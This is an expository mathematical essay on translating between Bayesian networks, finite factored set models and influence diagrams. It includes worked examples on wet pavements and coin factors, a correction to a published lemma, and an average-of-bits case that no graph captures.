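# Translating between Bayesian networks, factored set models and influence diagrams

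## The three kinds of model and what a translation must keep

Bayesian networks, factored set models and influence diagrams are three ways to describe a situation with finitely many possible outcomes, in which some things depend on others. A Bayesian network is a graph with a node for each variable, arrows that show dependence and a table of probabilities at each node. A factored set model expresses a set of possibilities as a product of independent factors, much as 12 can be written as 3 × 4, and treats every variable as a function of those factors. An influence diagram looks like a Bayesian network, except that some nodes are choices somebody makes and others are quantities that person wants to be large.

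All three kinds of model can often describe the same story, such as a gardener deciding whether to run a sprinkler. Translating from one kind to another can lose something, and what is lost depends on the pair. Published theorems cover some of these translations, but others have to be worked out by hand on examples small enough to check.

### Bayesian networks and their causal versions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl wanted to model how people draw conclusions from uncertain evidence. The textbook approach started with a single table giving a probability for every combination of facts, and Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, called this a distorted picture of human reasoning. People find it easy to judge a few related propositions at a time, and a Bayesian network is built from these local judgments.

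Formally, it is a directed acyclic graph (no route along the arrows leads back to its start) with a probability table for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. The joint distribution is the product of the tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The stock example comes from Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry that dates from 1997. The season influences both rain and the sprinkler, rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. The product is then

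P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

If every variable has two values (with the season either dry or rainy), the tables hold 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 free numbers, while an unrestricted distribution over the 32 combinations of values has 31. The tables need fewer numbers because some arrows are missing. For instance, no arrow runs from season to slippery, because the season affects slipperiness only through rain, sprinkler and wetness.

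Missing arrows imply independences, and d-separation is the test for reading them off. Take two variables and a set S of variables whose values one already knows. A path between the two, whichever way its arrows point, is open or blocked depending on how the arrows meet at each node along it:

- In a chain, rain → wet → slippery, the path is open until S contains the middle node. Once one knows that the pavement is wet, news of rain does not change the odds that it is slippery.
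- In a fork, rain ← season → sprinkler, the same rule holds. Rain is evidence about the sprinkler only while the season is unknown.
- In a collider, rain → wet ← sprinkler, the rule flips. The path is blocked by default and opens when S contains the middle node or any of its descendants. On a wet pavement, learning that it did not rain makes the sprinkler a likelier culprit.

One blocked node blocks the whole path, and two variables are d-separated given S when S blocks every path between them. So rain and sprinkler are d-separated given the season, but not given the season and slippery, because slippery is a descendant of wet.

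Variables that pass this test are independent in every distribution that the graph allows, and variables that fail it are dependent in at least one. A particular distribution can also have independences that the graph does not imply. For example, if the table for Y in the graph X → Y has identical rows for both values of X, then X and Y are independent even though an arrow joins them. A graph is a perfect map of a distribution when it implies exactly the independences that the distribution has. In this example, the perfect map is the graph with no arrow.

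The arrows do not yet have a causal meaning, since X → Y and Y → X fit exactly the same joint distributions. A causal Bayesian network adds a rule for setting a variable from outside, which is to delete the arrows into it, fix its value, and leave all the other tables unchanged. Pearl writes turning the sprinkler on as do(sprinkler = on). This differs from observing that the sprinkler is on. Suppose the two seasons are equally likely, the probability of rain is 0.1 in the dry season and 0.6 in the rainy one, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put the probability of the dry season at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8, and that of rain at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season from doing so, so their probability of rain stays at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

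A structural causal model replaces each table with a function. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) writes it as Vⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Uⱼ), where PAⱼ stands for the variable's parents and Uⱼ is a noise term that contains all the randomness. This extra detail lets the model answer counterfactual questions, meaning questions about what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. Suppose that 10% of pavements are oily and slippery in any weather, 60% are smooth and slippery only when wet, and 30% are rough and never slippery. If we wet a random pavement, it will be slippery with probability 0.7. But if we see that a dry pavement is slippery, it must be oily, so it would certainly have been slippery had it been wet. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives the usual names for the three steps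 of this reasoning: abduction (infer the noise from what happened), action (change the variable) and prediction (recompute the rest).

A causal Bayesian network holds only the table of probabilities that a pavement is slippery, 0.7 when wet and 0.1 when dry, which is not enough to answer the question. An odder mix of pavements, with 10% slippery only when dry, 70% slippery only when wet and 20% never slippery, gives the same table but the opposite answer.

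### Factored sets, histories and structural time

Pearl's methods can often infer from statistics which of several variables comes first, but only after someone has chosen the variables. Garrabrant (2021) wanted to avoid that choice, so *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* starts from a bare set of outcomes and considers every variable that can be defined on it. Garrabrant dropped graphs because many of these variables are functions of one another, which causes problems for graph methods.

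A factorisation of a set is a collection of ways to split the set into parts. Each split, called a factor, has at least two parts, and choosing one part from each factor always gives parts with exactly one element in common. For the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, the splits {0,1} | {2,3} and {0,2} | {1,3} form a factorisation. For example, {2,3} and {0,2} share only the element 2, and each of the other three choices also gives exactly one shared element. The splits {0,1} | {2,3} and {0} | {1,2,3} do not form a factorisation, because {2,3} and {0} share no element. The size of a set is the product of the number of parts in each factor, so a set with three or five elements has only the trivial factorisation, whose single factor puts each element in its own part.

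Three years later, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues restated the theory in terms of random variables in *Factored Space Models* (2024). They call a factored set model a "factored space model" and use "structural independence" for what Garrabrant had called conditional orthogonality. Matthias Mayer recast the formalism and found a neater proof of its main theorem, while Magdalena Wache worked out how Bayesian networks relate to it.

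A factored set model consists of a factored set and a map from its elements to observations. The map is needed because the observations may have too little structure. For example, if we toss two coins and report only the number of heads, the three possible reports have no interesting factorisation. But the four underlying possibilities 00, 01, 10 and 11 (with 1 for heads) have one factor per coin, and the map sends them to 0, 1, 1 and 2. The factored set and map model a distribution over the reports if some choice of independent probabilities for the factors reproduces it. They cannot model a distribution in which two heads and no heads each have probability 1/2. If the coins land heads with probabilities p and q, these reports have probabilities pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). Both equal 1/2 only if p + q = 1 and pq = 1/2, but two numbers that sum to 1 have a product of at most 1/4.

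The number of heads is a derived variable, a deterministic function of other variables. A graph needs a separate node for each derived variable. In a factored set, every variable is already a function of the factors, so the number of heads is treated the same way as the first coin.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The first coin has history {1}, and the variable "do the coins agree?" has history {1, 2}. Given an event C, the history is the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within C, provided that C places no joint constraint on those factors and the remaining ones. This second condition means that C equals the product of the combinations it allows for the factors in the set and the combinations it allows for the rest.

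Garrabrant and colleagues explain the second condition with the two coins. Let C be the event that they agree, {00, 11}. The first coin determines itself, so the set {1} meets the first condition. But C allows both values of each coin, and the product of those values has four elements, while C has two. So {1} fails the second condition, and the history of the first coin given C is {1, 2}. The second coin has the same history given C. This is the result we would want, since anyone who knows that the coins agree can learn the value of both by looking at one. Without the second condition there would be no smallest set, because within C either coin determines the first, and the sets {1} and {2} have no elements in common.

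| Variable | History | History given that the coins agree |
|---|---|---|
| First coin | {1} | {1, 2} |
| Second coin | {2} | {1, 2} |
| Number of heads | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Do the coins agree? | {1, 2} | empty |

The top two rows are the collider again, in different clothes. Two unrelated causes become related once one knows their common effect.

X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value have no factor in common. A theorem equates this with independence in every distribution that makes the factors independent, so an accident of one distribution does not count. With two fair coins, for example, the first coin is statistically independent of whether the coins agree, because they agree with probability 1/2 whatever the first coin does. The histories {1} and {1, 2} overlap all the same, and the independence is fragile. Let the second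 coin land heads 51% of the time, and the coins agree with probability 0.51 after a first head and 0.49 after a first tail. (Garrabrant and colleagues put the bias on the first coin, which is a slip. As long as the second coin is fair, the first stays independent of agreement however biased it is.)

Structural time is an order on variables. X comes before Y when the history of X is contained in the history of Y, and strictly before when Y's history is larger. The first coin comes strictly before "do the coins agree?", while neither coin comes before the other. If the factors are revealed one by one, any group of them that is guaranteed to settle Y is also guaranteed to settle X. A group that settles Y only for some values of the factors may not settle X. For example, "are both coins heads?" and "do the coins agree?" have the same history, but a single tail settles only the first question.

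### Influence diagrams

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented them in the mid-1970s. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) recall that one diagram replaced several kinds of tree that had been clumsy to use together. Their founding paper, reprinted as *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), aimed at a description formal enough for a computer and plain enough for people with no technical training. Artificial intelligence researchers mostly adopted Bayesian networks instead. In *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, Pearl (2005) attributed this to the original diagrams' lack of a worked-out account of independence or of efficient inference.

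An influence diagram has three types of node. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) follows the usual drawing conventions, with circles for chance nodes, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. Utilities are real numbers, and the decision maker wants to maximise their expected sum. An arrow into a chance or utility node works as in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which shows what the decision maker knows when choosing.

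A decision node has no probability table until the decision maker supplies one. That table is a policy, a rule giving the choice (or a distribution over choices) for each possible observation. In an example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a program recommends a calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The recommendation is the decision and fitness is the utility. If we add a chance node for whether the user is active or sedentary, and the program chooses among three intakes, it has 3² = 9 deterministic policies when there is an arrow from activity to recommendation and 3 when there isn't. A policy gives the decision node a table like any other node's, so the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. One can then compute the policy's expected utility and compare it with that of other policies.

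The arrows of an influence diagram need not be causal. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) calls a diagram whose arrows are causal a "causal influence diagram".

Researchers who study AI agents can use all three formalisms. A causal graph describes the environment and how an action would affect it. An influence diagram adds the agent's goal and what it can observe, and Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to derive a graphical test for which variables the agent has an incentive to control. Factored sets are useful when the agent's own predictions must be modelled too. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant told Filan that an agent chooses using a model of the consequences, and that this model is something like a coarse copy of them. In a graph, that tends to create a loop from consequences to model to choice and back to consequences. In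 a factored set, a coarse version of a variable never comes later than the detailed version, so the model could come first, then the choice, then the consequences. This is not a theorem, and Garrabrant described it as a hope that had driven years of work.

### Five things a translation can keep

The claim that one kind of model "embeds" in another is ambiguous unless we specify what the embedding preserves. There are at least five possibilities, and proving that an embedding preserves one does not prove that it preserves the others.

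The first thing a translation must keep is the whole set of distributions over the observed variables. Matching one distribution is too easy, because every distribution has a factored set model with a single factor, as Garrabrant and colleagues remark. Translating two independent coins that way, into one factor with four values, gives a model that also fits coins that always match, which the original excluded.

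That translation also loses the independences, because both coins now have the same history. A translation keeps the independences only if the new model's test (d-separation in a graph, structural independence in a factored set) gives the same result as the old model's for every X, Y and Z. Fitting the right distributions is not always enough, because d-separation can miss independences that hold when one variable is a fixed function of another.

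A translation must also keep the effects of interventions. The graphs rain → wet and wet → rain fit the same distributions, and neither implies any independences. But wetting the pavement with a hose can change the chance of rain in the second graph and not in the first. More generally, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without added assumptions, the distribution of the observed variables never determines all the effects of interventions.

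As the example of the two pavement mixes showed, models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts these questions into three layers, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. An answer at a higher layer includes the answers below it, but according to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), a higher layer cannot in general be reduced to a lower one. One exception is a fully deterministic model, where the interventions determine the counterfactuals because there is no noise left to infer.

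A translation can preserve the last candidate, the ranking of policies by expected utility, even if it changes the probabilities of everything that has no bearing on utility. It can also replace each utility u with 2u + 3, because every expected utility then changes in the same way. Preserving only the order of the outcomes is not enough. A sure 4 beats an even chance of 0 or 7, which averages 3.5, but if the utilities are squared, the gamble averages 24.5 and beats the sure 16. The translation must also keep the policies themselves. Losing the arrow from activity to recommendation removes six of the diet program's nine policies, possibly including the best one.

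## How a three-node Bayesian network becomes a factored set model

Garrabrant and colleagues give a recipe for turning any finite Bayesian network into a factored set model. The recipe preserves the set of distributions, the independences and the order of the variables, so one variable is an ancestor of another (a path of arrows leads from the first to the second) exactly when it comes strictly earlier in structural time. A chain of three variables is enough to show how this works.

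### One coin for each row of each table

Take the chain A → B → C, where A = 1 if it rained overnight, B = 1 if the pavement is wet in the morning and C = 1 if the pavement is slippery. Suppose rain has probability 0.3. The pavement is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2 after a night without rain (from sprinklers or dew), and it is slippery with probability 0.7 when wet and 0.1 when dry.

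The three tables have five rows in total, one for A, two for B and two for C. The recipe turns each row into a factor. Each factor is like a biased coin tossed in advance.

| Coin | Probability of landing 1 | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | A |
| b₀ | 0.2 | B, if A = 0 |
| b₁ | 0.9 | B, if A = 1 |
| c₀ | 0.1 | C, if B = 0 |
| c₁ | 0.7 | C, if B = 1 |

An element of the factored set is a list of results for all five coins, so there are 2⁵ = 32 elements. Each element determines A, B and C. In one element, for example, a, b₀, b₁, c₀ and c₁ land 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Since a = 1, it rained. B then equals b₁, which is 1, so the pavement is wet. Since B = 1, C equals c₁, which is 0, so the pavement isn't slippery. The coins b₀ and c₀ don't affect B or C here. The factored set model consists of the 32 elements and the map that sends each one to its values of A, B and C.

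The network gives this outcome (rain, wet, not slippery) a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081. In the factored set, the outcome requires a = 1, b₁ = 1 and c₁ = 0, while b₀ and c₀ can land either way. That leaves four elements:

| b₀ | c₀ | Probability of the element |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.081 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.05832 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.081 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.00648 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.081 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.01458 |
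| 1 | 1 | 0.081 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00162 |

They add up to 0.081 again. The other seven outcomes work the same way, because each has four elements, one for each combination of results from the two idle coins, and the probabilities of those combinations sum to 1.

### The histories of rain and slipperiness

A and C are dependent in the chain by d-separation, but they become independent once we know B. We should get the same result from their histories in the factored set.

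Before conditioning on any variable, the history of A is {a}, the history of B is {a, b₀, b₁}, and the history of C is all five coins. The histories of A and C both contain the coin a, so A and C are structurally dependent.

Now suppose that B = 1. Within this event C always equals c₁, and the event doesn't constrain c₁, so the history of C is {c₁}. The coin a still determines A, but the event ties a to the other coins. Of the eight ways that a, b₀ and b₁ can land, only four give B = 1: 010, 011, 101 and 111. These four include both values of a and three pairs of values for b₀ and b₁. A product of those two sets would have 2 × 3 = 6 outcomes, so the event isn't a product. Grouping a with only b₀ or only b₁ fails for the same reason, because the product would again have six outcomes. The history of A given B = 1 is therefore {a, b₀, b₁}.

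b₀ belongs there because it affects how strongly a wet pavement points to rain, even though it has no effect on a rainy night. With the numbers above, the pavement is wet with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. If the pavement were wet on 40% of dry nights, this probability would drop to 0.27 / 0.55, or about 0.49.

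The case B = 0 is the mirror image, with c₀ in place of c₁:

| Variable | History | History given B = 0 | History given B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {a} | {a, b₀, b₁} | {a, b₀, b₁} |
| B | {a, b₀, b₁} | empty | empty |
| C | all five coins | {c₀} | {c₁} |

For both values of B, the histories of A and C share no coin. So A and C are structurally independent given B, which agrees with d-separation.

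### Any finite network

In general, the recipe makes one factor per node for each setting of the node's parents, with the same possible values as the node. The node takes the value of the factor that matches its parents' actual values. Because the graph has no cycles, we can compute these values from the roots down. A node's factors form its block, so the chain has the blocks {a}, {b₀, b₁} and {c₀, c₁}.

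Garrabrant and colleagues prove three things about this construction:

- A distribution factorises over the graph exactly when the factored set model can reproduce it.
- Two sets of nodes are d-separated given another set exactly when they are structurally independent given it.
- A node is an ancestor of another exactly when it comes strictly before it in structural time.

The proof about distributions generalises the coin calculation. An outcome assigns a value to every node. An element produces that outcome exactly when, at each node, the factor matching the parents' values in the outcome has the value assigned to that node. This condition involves a different factor for each node. If the factors are independent, the outcome's probability is therefore a product with one term per node, which is the formula for a Bayesian network whose table rows are the factors' distributions. Conversely,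 giving each factor the distribution in its row reproduces any given set of tables.

The proof that d-separation is equivalent to structural independence has three steps. We saw that d-separation is equivalent to independence in every distribution that factorises over the graph. We just proved that these are the distributions that come from independent factors. A theorem we will come to shortly shows that independence in all of these distributions is equivalent to structural independence.

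A node's history consists of its own block and the blocks of all its ancestors, so histories are enough to determine ancestry. If A is an ancestor of B, B's history contains all of A's history plus B's own block. Otherwise, A's block is missing from B's history.

The distribution of the nodes does not determine structural time. The reversed chain C → B → A fits the same distributions as A → B → C, and its factored set model also has five factors and 32 elements, but now C has the smallest history and A the largest. Garrabrant and colleagues show that structural time can be defined in terms of independence: X comes before Y exactly when everything structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. In the original chain, the coin b₁ is independent of A but not of B, so B does not come before A. This comparison needs a variable other than the nodes, because every pair of nodes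 in the chain is dependent.

Structural time alone does not fix the graph either. Adding an arrow from A to C changes no ancestors. But C's table then has four rows, and the model has seven factors and 128 elements. Given B = 1, C still depends on a, so A and C are no longer structurally independent given B. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, points out that the two kinds of information together are enough. The d-separations determine which nodes an arrow joins, and ancestry determines which way each arrow points. (Mayer writes the ancestor relation the wrong way round. As the chain shows, the ancestor is the variable with the smaller history.)

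So the translation preserves all the information in the graph. Translating a factored set model into a Bayesian network is harder, because some factored set models have independences that no graph over the same variables can match.

### A lemma that fails when a row is never used

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the result about distributions from a stronger claim, their Lemma 5.3, that the map from product distributions on the factors to joint distributions on the nodes is a bijection. Every joint distribution that factorises over the graph should therefore come from exactly one set of coin biases.

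This is false when some setting of the parents has probability zero. Move the pavement to a desert where it never rains, so that a = 1 has probability 0. Then b₁ never settles anything, and its bias cannot affect A, B or C. Suppose b₁ lands 1 with probability 0.9 in one model and 0.5 in another, and the remaining coins are as before. The element 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.1944 in the first model and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.108 in the second, so these are different product distributions. But both give the same joint distribution:

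| A | B | C | Probability in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

The published proof goes wrong where it computes the probability of a factor's value given the parents' values, and then drops the condition "by independence". That conditional probability is undefined if the parents' values have probability zero. Assigning it a number by convention wouldn't help, because the two models above would still give the same joint distribution.

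The lemma is easily repaired by restricting it to distributions in which every setting of every node's parents has positive probability, because each coin's bias is then a conditional probability that can be calculated from the joint distribution. The results that rely on the lemma don't require a bijection, only that every product distribution gives a joint distribution that factorises over the graph, and that every such joint distribution comes from at least one product distribution. The argument in the previous subsection shows both without using division.

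An idle row can still matter for other purposes. Someone who wants to predict the effect of making it rain in the desert needs to know the bias of b₁, which they can't learn from any amount of data on the desert's ordinary weather.

### Why disjoint histories are the right test

The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, which Garrabrant proved and named in 2021, equates structural independence with independence in every product distribution. It applies to any functions of the factors in every finite factored set, whether or not the set comes from a graph.

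One half of the theorem, soundness, is that disjoint histories guarantee independence. The chain shows why. The event B = 1 is a product of the four allowed combinations of a, b₀ and b₁ and the four combinations of c₀ and c₁. So the probabilities split in the same way:

- P(B = 1) = 0.41
- P(A = 1, B = 1) = 0.27
- P(B = 1, C = 1) = 0.41 × 0.7 = 0.287
- P(A = 1, B = 1, C = 1) = 0.27 × 0.7 = 0.189

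Independence given B = 1 means that 0.27 × 0.287 equals 0.189 × 0.41. Both products are 0.27 × 0.41 × 0.7 = 0.07749, and they would equal each other for any other biases. The general proof uses the same argument for arbitrary events.

The other half, completeness, is harder to prove. It requires that whenever two histories overlap, the variables are dependent in at least one product distribution. For A and C in the chain, with B unknown, we can find such a distribution directly. Rain raises the probability of a slippery pavement by (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.42. In general, this product is zero only if b₀ and b₁ have the same bias or c₀ and c₁ do, so A and C are dependent for nearly all choices of biases. The theorem, however, needs an argument that works for every trio of variables.

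Garrabrant's proof turns events into polynomials. For each coin, introduce one symbol for landing 1 and another for landing 0, say b₁ and b₁′. An element becomes the product of its five symbols, and an event becomes the sum of its elements. The event B = 1 has 16 elements, and its polynomial is

[a′b₀(b₁ + b₁′) + ab₁(b₀ + b₀′)] · (c₀ + c₀′) · (c₁ + c₁′)

If we replace each symbol by its probability, the last two brackets become 1 and the first becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, the probability that the pavement is wet. None of the three brackets splits into smaller polynomials. Garrabrant proves that such irreducible pieces correspond to the smallest groups of factors that the event ties together, here {a, b₀, b₁}, {c₀} and {c₁}.

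Suppose now that X and Y are independent given Z in every product distribution. Then for all values x, y and z,

P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z)

We can replace each probability with the event's polynomial. The equation still holds for any positive values of the symbols, since we can rescale the values for each factor to add up to 1. Two polynomials that agree for all positive inputs are identical, so the polynomial for z divides the product of the polynomials for (x, z) and (y, z).

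If an irreducible polynomial divides a product, it divides one of the terms, just as a prime number does. Each irreducible piece of the polynomial for z must therefore divide the polynomial for (x, z) for every x, or the polynomial for (y, z) for every y. If it failed for some x and some y, it couldn't divide the product of those two polynomials. When a piece divides all the polynomials for X, its factors can vary freely within z without affecting X, so they are not in X's history. The same goes for Y, so no factor is in both histories.

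In the chain, the polynomials for (B = 1, C = 1) and (B = 1, C = 0) both contain the long first bracket. They differ only in that one has c₁ and the other has c₁′ where the polynomial for B = 1 has c₁ + c₁′. So a, b₀ and b₁ are outside the history of C given B = 1, as we found by counting combinations.

The newer proof in Garrabrant and colleagues does not use irreducible pieces. In this proof, a factor is irrelevant to an event E given C if changing that factor's probabilities alone never changes P(E | C). Changing the bias of b₀ moved the probability of rain given a wet pavement from 0.66 to 0.49, so b₀ is relevant to rain given a wet pavement. The factor c₁ is irrelevant to it.

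Suppose that events E and F are independent given C in every product distribution, and take two product distributions P and Q that differ in only one factor. Their average is also a product distribution, since they agree on all the other factors. Independence must therefore hold in P, in Q and in the average. Writing out the three equations and cancelling terms leaves

(P(E | C) − Q(E | C)) · (Q(F | C) − P(F | C)) = 0

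So switching from P to Q can change the probability of E or that of F, but not both. A further argument extends this to all pairs of distributions, so no factor can be relevant to both events. The longest part of the proof then shows that the factors relevant to an event are exactly those in its history. I find this proof more useful than the other for understanding what a history is, because it shows that an event's history is the set of factors whose probabilities can affect the probability of the event.

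Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger version of the theorem, which requires independence only for all product distributions in some small open region. This means the independence must still hold after any sufficiently small change to the factors' probabilities. That is enough because, again, a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

### The size of the translation

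Let k be the number of values a node can take and r the number of settings of its parents, with r = 1 for a root. The node contributes r factors with k values each. So the model has

- as many factors as the sum of r over all nodes, and
- as many elements as the product of kʳ over all nodes.

For the chain, this gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 factors and 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 elements, compared with 8 joint outcomes. For the five-variable sprinkler network with a two-valued season, it gives 11 factors and 2¹¹ = 2,048 elements, compared with 32 outcomes. A binary node with ten binary parents needs 1,024 factors, which alone have 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, more than 10³⁰⁸.

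The list of factors is no longer than the list of rows in the tables, which the network has to store anyway. Only writing out the set's elements one by one is impractical, and nobody needs to do that to answer questions about the nodes, since d-separation gives the same answers from the graph.

Another translation, based on structural causal models, uses a single noise factor for each node. B's factor determines both whether the pavement is wet after rain and whether it is wet after a dry night. It therefore has four values: never wet, wet only after rain, wet only after a dry night, and always wet. This factor combines b₀ and b₁. If we do the same for C, the chain has three factors with 2, 4 and 4 values, so the set again has 32 elements.

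The glued model fits the same joint distributions over A, B and C, so by the theorem it has the same structural independences among them. For instance, the history of A given B = 1 consists of a and B's noise factor, while the history of C consists of C's noise factor.

With fewer noise values, the model can't represent some distributions. For example, if we remove the value "wet only after a dry night", rain can never make a wet pavement less likely. More generally, consider a table for B that contains only zeros and ones. The noise can produce this table only if one of its values matches every row. A node with k values and r parent settings has kʳ such tables, so its noise needs at least kʳ values to produce them all. Fewer can be enough if we already know the mechanism. If the pavement is wet whenever it rained or a sprinkler ran, the noise needs only two values, one for the sprinkler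 running and one for it not running.

Gluing allows more freedom in choosing probabilities. Two separate coins have two biases, while one factor with four values has three free probabilities. The glued chain therefore has 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 free probabilities, though the joint distribution of A, B and C depends on only 5 numbers. The extra freedom does not affect what anyone can observe, but it does affect counterfactuals.

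### Beyond finite sets

All of this assumes finitely many factors, each with finitely many values. That rules out continuous quantities such as temperature, counts without an upper limit, and processes with infinitely many steps.

The recipe breaks down if a parent is continuous. If A were the amount of rain in millimetres, B would need a separate coin for every possible amount, and so uncountably many coins. B could depend on any of these coins, but the standard construction assigns probabilities only to events that depend on countably many, so the probability that B = 1 could not be defined in the usual way. Using one noise factor per node avoids this difficulty and is therefore the more natural starting point for continuous models.

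With infinitely many factors, a variable's history can be undefined, even when each factor is just a coin. Garrabrant gives the example of whether only finitely many coins in an infinite row land heads. The answer stays the same if we ignore the first coin, or the first million. No coin is in every set that determines the answer, so there is no smallest such set to be the history.

In another of Garrabrant's examples, the theorem seems to fail. Given infinitely many coins, let X be whether they all land heads and Y whether they all land tails. No product distribution gives both events a positive probability. For "all heads" to have positive probability, the coins' chances of tails must shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and then "all tails" has probability zero. An event with probability zero is independent of everything. So X and Y are independent in every product distribution, although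 their histories should overlap because both depend on every coin. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem holds for finitely many factors with infinitely many values.

Others soon took up the infinite case. GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* index lists "Countably Factored Spaces" from September 2021 and three posts by Mayer from late 2023 on "measurable factor spaces". Mayer announces a fundamental theorem in the last one.

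The full version is in Mayer's work, which began as a master's thesis at the University of Bonn. It allows any number of factors and continuous values, but it requires a reference distribution that fixes in advance which events have probability zero. The theorem covers only the product distributions that give probability zero to the same events as the reference. This removes the problem with the infinite row of coins, because at least one of "all heads" and "all tails" has probability zero under the reference. The corresponding variable is therefore effectively a constant, and its history is empty.

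Conditioning also has to change. If Z is a temperature, each exact value of Z typically has probability zero, so we cannot work out a history for each value separately. Mayer instead defines a single history that varies with Z and ignores differences of probability zero. X and Y are independent given Z in all the permitted distributions exactly when their histories are disjoint in this sense. In the wet pavement example, we tested for a product structure one value of Z at a time, but Mayer gives a counterexample showing that this method does not always work.

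This covers the case that Garrabrant conjectured, but only relative to a reference distribution. Finite sets don't need one, because the uniform distribution gives every element a positive probability. Mayer leaves to future work whether the general theory can do without one.

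## An average and its parts, which no Bayesian network captures fully

Every finite Bayesian network has a factored set model with the same independences, but the reverse is false. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the average of several numbers and a noisy reading of that average, though two bits are enough to show it.

Suppose two machines run independently, each half the time. X₁ is 1 when the first machine is running and 0 when it isn't, and X₂ is the same for the second machine. Y is the average of X₁ and X₂. A gauge displays Z = Y + N, where the error N is independent of the machines and equals 1/2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

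| X₁ | X₂ | Y | Z without an error | Z with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |

The factored set has one factor for each machine and one for the gauge's error. If we label them 1, 2 and n, the histories are:

| Variable | History | Given Y = 0 or Y = 1 | Given Y = 1/2 | Given both bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
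| The two bits together | {1, 2} | empty | {1, 2} | empty |
| Y | {1, 2} | empty | empty | empty |
| Z | {1, 2, n} | {n} | {n} | {n} |

Once we know Y, the bits and the gauge have disjoint histories, so the bits are independent of Z given Y. For example, when exactly one machine is running, the gauge shows 1/2 with probability 0.8, whichever machine it is.

Y is also independent of Z given the bits. The bits leave Y only one possible value, so its history given the bits is empty and can't overlap with Z's. Someone who has looked at both machines already knows the average, so they learn nothing more about it from the gauge.

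But Z depends on the bits and Y. For instance, a reading of 1 raises the probability that both machines are running from 0.25 to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67.

### Why one graph is not enough

The obvious graph has the arrows X₁ → Y ← X₂ and Y → Z. It implies that the bits are independent of Z given Y, but not that Y is independent of Z given the bits, because d-separation never separates two nodes joined by an arrow.

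No other graph does better, because d-separation satisfies the intersection axiom. For the machines, this means that if Z is separated from the bits given Y, and from Y given the bits, then Z is separated from all three with nothing known. The average satisfies both conditions but violates the conclusion.

We can show that d-separation obeys the axiom by considering any graph in which a path from Z to X₁, X₂ or Y is open when we know nothing. This path contains no collider. We follow it from Z and stop at the first of the three variables. If we stop at Y, the stretch we followed contains neither bit, so learning the bits doesn't block it, and the graph doesn't separate Y from Z given the bits. If we stop at a bit, the stretch doesn't contain Y, so learning Y doesn't block it, and the graph doesn't separate that bit from Z given Y. The stretch may run through any other nodes, so the argument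 still holds if we add hidden variables.

Verma and Pearl (2013) point out in *Causal Networks*, a paper from 1988, that probabilities also obey the axiom if every combination of values is possible. The two conditions mean that P(z | x) = P(z | y) whenever x and y can occur together, where x is the values of the bits and y is the value of Y. If every x can occur with every y, all these probabilities must be equal for a given z, so Z is independent of the bits and Y together. When Y is an average of the bits, most pairs never occur. For example, Y is never 0 while both machines are running, so P(Z = 0 | Y = 0) can be 0.8 while P(Z = 0 | both running) is 0.

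The trouble therefore comes from exact determinism. If Y took a random value once in a million times, the gauge would give a little information about Y beyond what the bits give, and the obvious graph would be a perfect map again. But Y is the average of the bits by definition, so we can't dismiss the determinism as an idealisation, as we reasonably could if Y were a physical signal. Garrabrant and colleagues have such cases in mind, for instance the temperature of a gas as a function of the energies of its particles.

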